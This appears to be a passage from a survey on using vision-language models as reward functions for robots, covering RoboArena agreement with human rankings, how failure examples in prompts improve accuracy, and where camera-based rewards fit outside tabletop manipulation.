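Three reward models were compared with human rankings of real robot attempts from RoboArena. On picking up and placing objects, the models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs as people did. On tool use, they matched people on 52% to 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot pours nuts partly beside the plate, and two of the models keep raising the reward as the nuts spill.

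Adding examples of failure to one model's prompt improved its rankings, but the effect depended on the form of the examples. Written descriptions made little difference, while videos of failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, the model improved only when the examples also showed how the reward should change from moment to moment, and the gain was about 10%.

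Tian, Wu and Bajcsy answer several objections:

- Vision-language models have already seen many accidents on the internet. The reply is that those videos don't show which robot behaviour people would reject.
- The real problem may be that cameras can't record force, touch or sound. They reply that people judged the same behaviour well without such signals. This is only partly convincing, because Liang and colleagues found that hiding the decisive view made nearly every evaluator worse.
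- A model could report its uncertainty instead. But with only successes to learn from, nobody can measure how often it accepts a failure.
- Designers could write formal rules that a program can verify. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy accept that such rules are easier to debug, but consider them hard to extend to everything that can happen in an open environment. They expect the two approaches to complement each other.

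Other results partly support the argument. RoboReward's artificial failures didn't improve its grades on the RoboArena recordings, which suggests that they are a poor substitute for real ones. In the November benchmark, a model trained on failures and recoveries had the highest F1 for lost progress among the specialised evaluators with one camera, but it scored only 0.27 and missed most cases in which a robot undid something it had achieved. More failure data will probably help, but may not be enough. Designers can at least keep their recordings of failed attempts, since collecting them takes no extra work.

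### Goals that a camera can't see

Nearly all of this evidence comes from robot arms that handle objects on a table in front of cameras. One of the few exceptions is a reward for driving with goals stated in words, which Lee and colleagues list among earlier work. The surveys by Liang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues cover only robots, so they don't show whether anyone has built similar models for plants or buildings.

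A vision-language model is useful as a reward function when the outcome is easy to see but hard to put into a formula, like a cloth draped over a box. It is probably less useful in a heating plant, where meters already measure fuel use and temperature. The hard part there is usually determining how much money a degree of warmth is worth to the owner, which video of the boiler room can't show. Driving is in between, because a camera can show that a car has left its lane but not how many crashes per million trips are acceptable.

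A camera could still measure one term of a plant's reward, such as the amount of foam on a tank, while meters measure the rest. A language model could also judge from written summaries which of two days the plant ran better. Its choices would reflect what people in general prefer, though, so the owner should judge at least some of the same pairs to check whether their choices match.
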